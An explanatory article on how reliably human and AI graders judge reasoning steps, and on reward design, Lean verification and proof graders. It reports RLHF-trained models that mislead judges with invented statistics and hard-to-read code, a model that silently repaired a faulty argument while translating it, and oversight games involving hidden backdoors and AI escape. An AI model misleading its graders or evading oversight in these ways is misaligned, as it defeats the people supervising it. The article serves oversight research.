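| 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 5% |
| 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 11% |
| 40% | 4% | 10 | 91% | 38% |

The labeler in the second row rejects no more valid steps than the one in the first, but their approval is little better than a coin toss at showing that a step is valid. Their rejections are still informative because they rarely reject valid steps. The labeler in the third row rejects most valid steps, which can lose unfamiliar methods, but any step they accept is probably valid.

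Adding labelers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five labelers like the one in the second row judged a step independently and all accepted it, the chance that it was valid would rise from 61% to 91%. If all five fell for the same plausible fallacies, the chance would stay at 61%.

### How training uses up the information

A labeler's acceptance rates depend on what the model writes, and training changes that. Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 solutions are valid, 45 are obviously wrong, and 5 are wrong but convincing. A labeler accepts 95% of the valid solutions, none of the obviously wrong ones, and 95% of the convincing ones, which they can't tell from valid work. They therefore accept 9.5% of all wrong solutions, so they are 10 times as likely to accept a valid solution as a wrong one.

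If training on these labels removes the obvious errors and leaves the other two kinds of solution in the same proportion, the model improves, and 91% of its solutions are valid. But the labeler accepts 95% of the valid solutions and 95% of the wrong ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. The labels no longer help identify the 9% that are wrong, and more training on the same labels doesn't favor valid solutions over wrong ones.

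The outcome is worse on problems the model can't solve. With no valid solutions to reinforce, training rewards only convincing errors and makes them more common.

### Human judges before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to imitate human ratings, and a language model then learns to earn high scores from it. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter language models this way. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

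In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each output. In the other task, the model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

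After training, people approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the share that was correct barely changed. The last column of the table gives the highest possible probability that an approved output is correct, if half of all outputs are correct. This figure assumes that judges accept every correct output, so the true probability is lower.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Highest justified confidence, before → after |
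|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% → 61% |
| Reading, from general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 68% → 59% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 77% → 68% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these acceptance rates from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, which are probably harder than average. Lack of effort does not explain why the judges got worse. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

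The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. In the reading task, it invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original model sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. In the programming task, it wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so the judges relied on tests they wrote themselves. Some of its wrong programs passed all of these tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

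The programming reward helps explain this. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest official tests. The model learned to satisfy checks of that kind. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people much less often. In OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment, however, training for correctness made solutions harder to judge.

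The models were small, and the judges gave one verdict on each output. Step labels might have worked better on the reading task, because a labeler could check the specific sentence containing an invented statistic against the passage. Wen and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest studying whether more detailed feedback is harder to exploit.

### Judges of differing ability

More time and expertise don't always solve the problem. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects correct and flawed solutions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict formal grammar. Specialists checked the material. Most of the medical reviewers were practising doctors, six licensed attorneys reviewed the legal arguments, and 17 of the 20 people who checked the graduate-level science questions had relevant doctorates. One Lojban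 reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language.

The researchers then asked five models to separate correct work from flawed work. The table shows how likely work is to be correct once a judge accepts it, calculated from the published acceptance rates and again starting from even odds. In law and Lojban, the judges assessed single sentences of an argument, which is close to labelling steps.

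| Judge | Medicine | Graduate science | Programs | Law, by sentence | Lojban, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 62% | – | 98% | 84% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 82% | 93% | 98% | 64% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 88% | 92% | 86% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 72% | 66% | 69% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 63% | 67% | 64% | 67% |

Doctors accepted 56% of the flawed medical answers, so their approval was about as informative as that of the hypothetical labeler who accepts 60% of wrong steps. The researchers had chosen these questions because GPT-4 got most of them wrong, so the answers contained many more plausible errors than usual. The questions were also hard to settle. The two doctors who first annotated each one could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on it, yet they agreed on only 52% of the questions that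 the researchers kept.

A judge's reliability in one subject is a poor guide to its reliability in another. An acceptance from o3-mini was almost conclusive evidence that a program was correct, but in law it was not much better than one from Llama. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in science because it was strict, accepting only 38% of the correct solutions and 4% of the flawed ones. A developer who used it to reward a model would leave most correct solutions unrewarded.

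Judges also rejected flawed solutions without finding the flaw. The next table compares how often each model rejected flawed solutions with how often it identified, in its explanation, the same error the expert found.

| Model | Medicine: rejected → named the error | Graduate science: rejected → named the error |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78% → 66% | 96% → 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% → 54% | 92% → 65% |
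| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% → 36% | 96% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 48% → 30% | 75% → 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% → 5% | 68% → 31% |

This matters more for step labels than for verdicts on whole solutions, because a judge who senses that something is wrong but blames the wrong step penalises a valid step and not the error. The figures may exaggerate the problem, because one of the Claude models in the table also decided whether two explanations matched, and experts can reasonably disagree about which step contains the first error.

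Judges did worst when a faulty explanation reached the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues gave them explanations that were right about whether a program worked but gave bad reasons. The best model identified the expert's objection in 24% of cases, and a second human programmer did so in 26%. Step labels have the most to add for this kind of error, because outcome supervision can't catch it, but the judges seldom agreed on what the error was.

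None of the flawed solutions came from a model that had been trained against these judges. GPT-4 wrote most of the science errors and experts then made many of them subtler, but a model rewarded when the judges accept its solutions might find errors that fool them more often.

### Why imperfect labels can still teach

A model can learn to be more accurate than the source of its labels. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that strong models trained on labels from weaker ones generally ended up more accurate than the weaker models. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. In 2024, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues studied easy-to-hard generalization by training reward models, including PRMs, on easier mathematics problems. They found that these reward models could help judge solutions to harder problems.

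Both results depend on what kind of mistakes the labels contain. Suppose a labeler mislabels 20% of steps at random. A model that learns to accept exactly the valid steps will match 80% of the labels. No general rule can match more, because random mistakes follow no pattern, so the strong model does best by learning which steps are valid.

Now suppose that the labeler's only mistake is to accept every wrong step that cites a plausible but false theorem, and that these make up 20% of all steps. A model that accepts only valid steps still matches 80% of the labels, but one that also accepts these wrong steps matches all of them. A strong model can learn this second rule too, and greater ability then makes it better at reproducing the labeler's mistakes.

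Human errors probably fall between these cases. Tiredness and misreading produce fairly random mistakes, whereas a confident tone and invented evidence fool many people in the same way. Reinforcement learning also lets a model earn reward by writing new examples that fool the labeler, which the strong model in Burns's experiments could not do because the weaker model had labeled its examples in advance.

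Easy-to-hard training avoids unreliable labels by collecting them on problems that people can judge reliably. The trained model must then recognise errors that look different on harder problems. In Zheng's *ProcessBench* study, the PRM trained on human labels was tested on Olympiad problems harder than those it had learned from. It accepted most correct solutions but missed the first error in most of the flawed ones.

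### Larger gaps in ability

Methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors go by the name of scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well they work as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, the scores that rank chess players. If an overseer's rating in a particular game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

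p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A gap of 400 points in the opponent's favour therefore leaves the overseer with a 1 in 11 chance. The researchers measured how these ratings changed with a model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In most of the games, an overseer gained more from extra ability than its opponent did. The exception was a game in which one model hid a fault in a program and another inspected the code. Stronger models won that game more often as attackers, but only because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked. They hid working faults no better than weaker models did.

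Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every stage must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In one of their examples, the overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the final opponent is 500 points stronger in general ability. If each point of general ability adds one point in the game, adding stages has the following effect.

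| Stages | Overseer's disadvantage at each stage | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that all stages succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |

Two stages are best here, but they help only slightly. If the overseer had no advantage against an equal opponent, one stage would be best. The researchers used the best number of stages to estimate the overseer's chance of success in the four games they tested, against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability.

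| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in a debate will pick the right side half the time, so debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, although it looks much the best. An approval with that accuracy is only about 1.07 times as likely to be right as wrong, so it provides almost no evidence.

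The estimates extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, and the researchers told those models to deceive instead of training them to. Results from simulated stories may not carry over to real oversight. The study's exact percentages are less useful than its finding that the outcome depends on the task and on whether overseers or their opponents gain more from being smarter. Developers may also have little practical experience to compare it with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

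### Grading problems that nobody has solved

In research mathematics, models already produce work for which no labeler has a reference solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered especially important and difficult.

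Most attempts at such problems fail, so accepted proofs will mostly be wrong unless the grader accepts valid proofs far more often than wrong ones. Suppose that 3% of the proofs a model submits are valid. If a referee accepts 95% of valid proofs and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted proof has only a 37% chance of being valid. If the referee accepts 60% of wrong ones, the chance is under 5%.

Epoch AI therefore required models to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, instead of asking people to judge the reasoning. A separate program, Comparator, then confirmed that each submission proved exactly the required statement, without extra assumptions or changed definitions. People still had to make sure that the Lean statement expressed the original problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that 50 of the statements came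 from an existing library and that Bloom reviewed the other 18, which an automated system had translated.

Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in attempts outside the benchmark's rules. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI.

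This kind of grading almost never accepts a wrong proof, but it rejects correct arguments that the model can't express in Lean. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model had resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to build up a known result that Lean's library lacked. Acceptance by such a strict checker is still strong evidence that a proof is right. If the checker accepted only one valid proof in ten but just one wrong proof in a million, an accepted proof would almost certainly be right even if 97% of submissions were wrong.

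The checker's verdict also doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the method. One of Astra's results disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. The proof had already passed when Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which made it easier for him to follow. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the proofs are certainly correct for practical purposes but that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" them.

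Human grading is possible but laborious. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems its contributors had already solved, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 written submissions. Besides correctness, they could assess novelty and clarity, which Lean can't, but someone has to repeat the work for every new model. Another Epoch benchmark uses custom programs to check objects such as graphs or algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician must confirm a passing solution before it counts in the headline results.

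### When acceptance still means that a step is valid

Step labels indicate whether steps are valid as long as the labeler rejects most of the wrong steps the model writes. A labeler less capable than the model may still be able to do this by recalculating the step, looking up the source it cites, or checking a certificate such as a factorisation or a Lean proof. Labels also remain useful if the labeler's mistakes are roughly random and the model has no opportunity to learn which of those mistakes lead to reward.

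A label measures only how persuasive a step is when the labeler judges by features that wrong steps can share with valid ones, such as fluency, confidence or results on a few simple tests, and the model is trained on those judgments. Both conditions held in Wen's experiment, where people had three to ten minutes, too little time to judge in a better way. Labels can become less tied to validity gradually during training, so a ratio measured on the original model's errors may be a poor guide to the final model's errors.

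Developers can detect the shift by giving labelers the current model's work on problems with known solutions and counting how many wrong steps the labelers accept. This test can't be run on problems whose solutions nobody knows. If the approval rate rises on those problems, the model may be making fewer mistakes, or its mistakes may have become more convincing.

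## Formal proof checkers and AI-assisted graders

Epoch AI had models write their proofs of Erdős's problems in Lean, a language that accepts any step that follows from its rules, however strange a mathematician would find it. Training a model on Lean's checks therefore won't discourage a valid method just because a judge doesn't recognise it. But the model has to express the method in Lean, and people still have to decide which statement it should prove and whether they understand the result. For proofs in ordinary language, developers train other models as graders, and these can learn the habits of the experts who scored their training examples.

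### A three-line proof

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* prints a proof that an early Lean prover found for a problem adapted from a 2020 school contest. The task is to show that for every whole number n from 9 upwards,

((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n!

is a perfect square, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. In Lean, this becomes the claim that some whole number x has a square equal to the expression.

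| Line of the proof | What it does |
|---|---|
| use n + 1 | Proposes n + 1 as the value of x, which leaves an equation to prove |
| field_simp [nat.factorial_ne_zero, pow_succ'] | Removes the division, using the fact that n! is never zero |
| ring_exp | Confirms by the rules of algebra that the two sides are equal |

On paper, (n + 2)! equals (n + 2)(n + 1)n! and (n + 1)! equals (n + 1)n!, so the expression simplifies to (n + 1)(n + 2 − 1), or (n + 1)².

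The first line gives no reason for choosing n + 1, and the proof never uses the condition that n is at least 9. Either could make a human marker suspicious. Lean accepts n + 1 as a guess because the next two lines confirm it, and the unused condition does no harm because the claim also holds for smaller n. But the proof is less informative than the paper version. Its last line names a procedure and leaves the algebra to the computer, so a reader learns that the two sides match but not why.

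OpenAI added each new proof by its prover to the training data. After eight rounds, the prover solved 41.2% of a set of olympiad-style problems, compared with 29.3% for the previous best system.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can confirm only the statement it receives, and small details can change what that statement means. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a careless translation of a claim about differences may be false, or true for a trivial reason. OpenAI's version of the factorial problem avoids this by treating the expression as a real number.

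Careful people make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. After people had written and reviewed the Lean statements, two AI models searched them for errors in three rounds, which revealed mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

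A Lean proof can also be valid when the written proof it is based on is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², a product that equals −1 at x = 0. The correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof.

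Labeling the steps of an ordinary chain of thought by translating them into Lean can be unreliable. The translator may repair a wrong step, and the solver would then get credit for it. It may also replace a valid step with a different one, in which case Lean accepting the translation is no evidence about the original.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the Lean version published with it. OpenAI announced the proof in September 2026. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and it reaches its result by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen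 says he thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The same paper argues that faithfully translating mathematical prose is in general harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. As with Wentworth's counterexample, the claim concerns every possible text, and a developer could avoid some of the difficulty by rewarding a model for writing less ambiguously.

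### Training on Lean's verdicts

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned from Lean on a much larger scale than OpenAI's early prover. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. AlphaProof then practised on about 80 million formal problems, with Lean checking its proofs. When a problem was especially hard, it could train on variants before trying again. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

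Automatic translation on this scale is bound to misstate some problems. These errors do little harm in training, because Lean can still check whether a proof of the misstated version is valid, but they matter when someone relies on the answer.

Like outcome supervision, Lean evaluates the finished proof, but it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the steps. A milder bias remains against methods that rely on results missing from Lean's library. The 1.2-million-line Erdős proof relied on such results.

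More recent systems do better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) compares several on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates. Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers trained it to call tools as it works, solved 11. AxiomProver solved all 12 and also produced Lean versions of solutions to open Erdős problems. By October 2026, its proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems had been accepted, six more than the next best system. Those theorems already had published proofs, so a system could in principle follow a human argument instead of finding its own.

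These scores count accepted proofs and don't measure how easily a mathematician could follow them. Anyone can inspect a formal proof line by line, but one line can stand for a whole calculation, as in the factorial example.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs for all of them. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that the company's records list no use in the main formal results of "sorry", a keyword that lets Lean skip a missing proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, introduced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with a much smaller share formalised. It promised Lean versions of "many" of the proofs, with more to follow.

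The 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the groups, or about 156, have a complete Lean proof. The share of manuscripts with such a proof is lower, because a group may contain several manuscripts. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counts 162, or 22%.

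A Lean file may also cover only part of a result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 groups and labels 19 as having a formal version of the main result. Five others have a formal version of only a companion result or some supporting lemmas. These labels are based on reading the files and texts, and not every proof was run through Lean.

OpenAI warned that some unformalised results could contain problems and promised to fix them quickly while keeping earlier versions public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a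 proof.

Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the three withdrawals.

Independent checking seems to have gone slowly. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Infobae reported in late November that the formalised share was still about 42%. It quoted Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of the whole collection.

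Lean can't show whether a result is valuable either. Leech and colleagues say the release contains apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but that ranking is based on AI models' assessments. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had also generated some of the questions, because they seemed too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. Michael Douglas of Harvard nevertheless called the release the start of a new era for mathematics.

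Readers had trouble with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the texts were AI junk and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A formal proof would make such a text more trustworthy without making it clearer.

OpenAI gave outside experts a larger role in its next announcements, in late October. One was a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long some problems must take to solve. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom had helped formulate the hypothesis, agreed to examine the disproof, and that OpenAI published its text and a Lean version at their request. The company withheld a 1,147-page proof in physics while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

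### A grader for written proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and a grader that can read them doesn't need them translated into Lean. Such a grader is hard to make reliable. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which learned to write proofs and assess them itself, trained against a grader called a verifier.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model write solutions to them. Mathematicians then scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof's problems and then give a score s′, with a reward of

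1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score. This rewards the verifier for the right score even if it invents the faults that justify it.

To prevent that, DeepSeek trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the faults the verifier reports exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's rating, along with a format check. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before.

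The prover writes a proof and an assessment of that proof. If both have the right format, its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (meta-verifier's rating of its assessment).

The rewards below assume that the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
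| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The prover earns more reward by reporting a real fault in its proof. But if the verifier wrongly gives 0 to a valid, unfamiliar proof, a prover that correctly labels the proof valid gets no reward, while one that reports a fault gets up to 0.24 if the meta-verifier accepts the fault as real. The reward then discourages the unfamiliar method and trains the prover to describe it as mistaken, which would mislead an overseer who reads the assessment.

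As proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no problems, the proof gets a score of 1. DeepSeek discards any other proof or sends it to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek says that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgment.

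With a lot of computing time, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the proofs that the system rated highest, so these results don't depend on the verifier's grading.

The verifier is designed to adopt some of its experts' preferences. A sound proof that omits details gets only 0.5, so the prover learns to spell out steps that a specialist might skip. This affects presentation and need not exclude any method. However, the verifier could also learn a preference about methods if the experts' scores reflected one, since it was rewarded for matching those scores. The scored proofs all came from one model's answers to contest problems, which probably included few truly unusual arguments.

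The meta-verifier limits this bias because the verifier has to identify an actual fault, and unfamiliarity doesn't count as one. But the meta-verifier was also trained on expert ratings, so it may share a blind spot. Automatic labelling tends to favour acceptance instead. It gives full marks when no fault can be substantiated, whether the proof is valid but unfamiliar or wrong in a way that is too hard to find. The contest results show that the proofs the system rated highest were mostly right, but they don't show how many valid proofs it rejected.

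### Searching for errors and checking them separately

A grader that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can check a calculation instead of judging the step by how it looks, but it may still raise too many false alarms. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how many invalid solutions a grader could reject while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a grader's ability.

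Their method, OSVerify, splits the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer divides the solution into smaller and smaller parts and suggests possible errors in each part and in the whole. The validator then classifies the suggested errors one at a time as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects a solution if the validator is confident enough that at least one error is serious.

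| Percentage of invalid solutions rejected | Putnam problems, gpt-oss-120b | Research problems, gpt-oss-120b | Putnam problems, gpt-5-mini | Research problems, gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vote of several verdicts | 38 | 36 | 58 | 43 |
| OSVerify | 70 | 58 | 83 | 60 |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 90 | 62 | – | – |

The zeros mean that a single verdict could not meet the 5% limit, so the only permissible policy was to accept every solution. On the Putnam problems, single verdicts from gpt-oss-120b rejected more than 10% of valid solutions.

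OSVerify works better because judging one suggested error is easier than judging a whole solution. On the research problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 at separating valid solutions from invalid ones and 0.90 at judging suggested errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Training the validator also directly targets false rejection. Nie and colleagues reward the validator for dismissing every error that the proposer suggests in a valid solution. If the training data included valid solutions that use unusual methods, this could teach the validator not to assume that an unusual step is wrong.

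The benefit for human reviewers depends on how rare valid proofs are. If a share p of proofs are valid, and a grader rejects a share c of invalid proofs and f of valid ones, the number that people must read for each valid proof they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f)).

If 3% of proofs are valid and there is no grader, people would read about 33 proofs on average to find a valid one. If a grader rejects 5% of valid proofs and accepts invalid ones at the rates for research problems, voting would reduce this number to about 23, and the trained version of OSVerify would reduce it to about 14.

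These rates apply only if the developer already knows which cut-off keeps false rejection at 5%. Nie and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small labelled sample or reusing one from similar problems. Reusing a cut-off is risky because PRMs with cut-offs chosen on easy problems rejected many more valid solutions to hard ones.

With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in research papers that other AI reviewers missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with strong models found no error, but OSVerify found one and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, which may or may not belong to the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes,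 but the main conclusions still held after revision.

A grader that accepted only flawless proofs would reject all 11 preprints, and a model trained on its verdicts would lose reward for sound ideas with repairable slips. DeepSeek's half mark reduces this problem, but current models have trouble telling repairable slips from serious errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) observes that models tend to confuse important errors in research papers with harmless typos, partly because both may involve only a couple of symbols.

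A critic can be useful even if its verdict is too unreliable to serve as a reward. DeepSeek showed its experts several AI analyses of a proof to point them to possible problems. The *Annals* team used its AI auditors in the same way and checked the findings by hand before changing any statement. A false alarm then wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can catch it before it leads to a false rejection.

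### Beyond mathematics and code

Lean can check any claim people can state exactly, including that a program meets its specification. People must still make sure the specification describes what they want. For a business plan, Lean could check the arithmetic in a forecast but not its assumptions about how customers will behave.

DeepSeek's method needs experts who largely agree on what makes a good argument. Mathematicians share a standard of rigour, but the doctors who annotated the *FindTheFlaws* questions often disagreed. A grader trained on scores from doctors who disagree would learn individual doctors' habits along with the medicine, and a meta-verifier trained on the same doctors' ratings could accept those habits as correct.

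OSVerify's division of labour could extend to other tasks, because a critic can point to a misquoted contract or an outdated price and a person can look it up. But developers would have to decide which errors are serious in each new setting. Nie and colleagues note that an error too small to matter in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production. For long-term plans, the validator may also be unable to judge whether an unfamiliar step is a mistake, because that can depend on events that haven't happened yet.

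## Rewards that supervise only some steps

Developers who must use an imperfect grader can still choose where its scores count. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often show whether an attempt succeeded. If an attempt reaches the right answer by a method the grader doesn't recognise, developers can ignore the grader's scores and base the reward on the check.

### Four attempts at one problem

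Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, and a PRM gives each one a step score between 0 and 1. Two reach the right answer, one by a familiar method and one by an unfamiliar one. The other two fail, but one is tidy and looks convincing. The last three columns give each attempt's reward minus the group's average. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.

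| Attempt | Step score | Steps alone | Outcome plus steps | Steps count only in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.85 | +0.375 |
| Correct, unfamiliar | 0.3 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.375 |
| Wrong, tidy | 0.8 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.225 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.85 | −0.525 |

With step scores alone, training favours the tidy failure over the unfamiliar solution. Adding 1 for a right answer corrects this, but training still reinforces the unfamiliar solution less than a third as strongly as the familiar one. In the last column, a failed attempt earns half its step score and a correct attempt earns 1 whatever its step score, so the unfamiliar and familiar solutions earn the same reward.

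As in the earlier two-method illustration, rewarding outcome plus steps can still discourage a correct unfamiliar solution when the rest of the group succeeds. If the other three attempts were all correct and familiar, with step scores of 0.9, the unfamiliar solution would get −0.45. Under the reward in the last column, all four attempts would earn 1, so none would be encouraged or discouraged.

### Labels up to the first error

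When labelers stop at the first mistake, a ten-step solution that goes wrong at step seven gets six positive labels, one negative label and three blanks. In general, if the first error is at step k, the label for step j is

1 if j < k, 0 if j = k, and missing if j > k.

Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to keep their comparison with outcome supervision simple. They point out that both kinds of supervision give the same information about a fully correct solution, namely that every step is correct. For a flawed solution, step labels also show where the mistake is.

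If a solution is sound and its answer has passed a check, any step that a step judge marks as wrong is the judge's mistake. Turning the judge off for correct answers therefore loses useful information only when the reasoning behind a correct answer is bad.

### Crediting the start of a failed attempt

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, turn first-error labels into a training reward. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a PRM only on attempts with wrong answers. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error, and the steps before it form the valid opening. The reward for a token is

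- 1 if it is the last token of a correct attempt,
- α if it ends the rewarded opening of a failed attempt,
- 0 otherwise.

Every token that leads up to a reward gets credit for it. With α set to 0.5, tokens in a correct attempt get a credit of 1, those in the valid opening of an incorrect attempt get 0.5, and those after the error get 0. Training then subtracts the group's average credit from each token's credit.

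Suppose the valid opening makes up 60% of the tidy failure and 20% of the other failure in the group of four. The average credit is then (1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.6. Both correct attempts get +0.4, the valid openings get −0.1, and everything after the errors gets −0.6. For more capable models, Liu and colleagues replace negative values on valid openings with zero.

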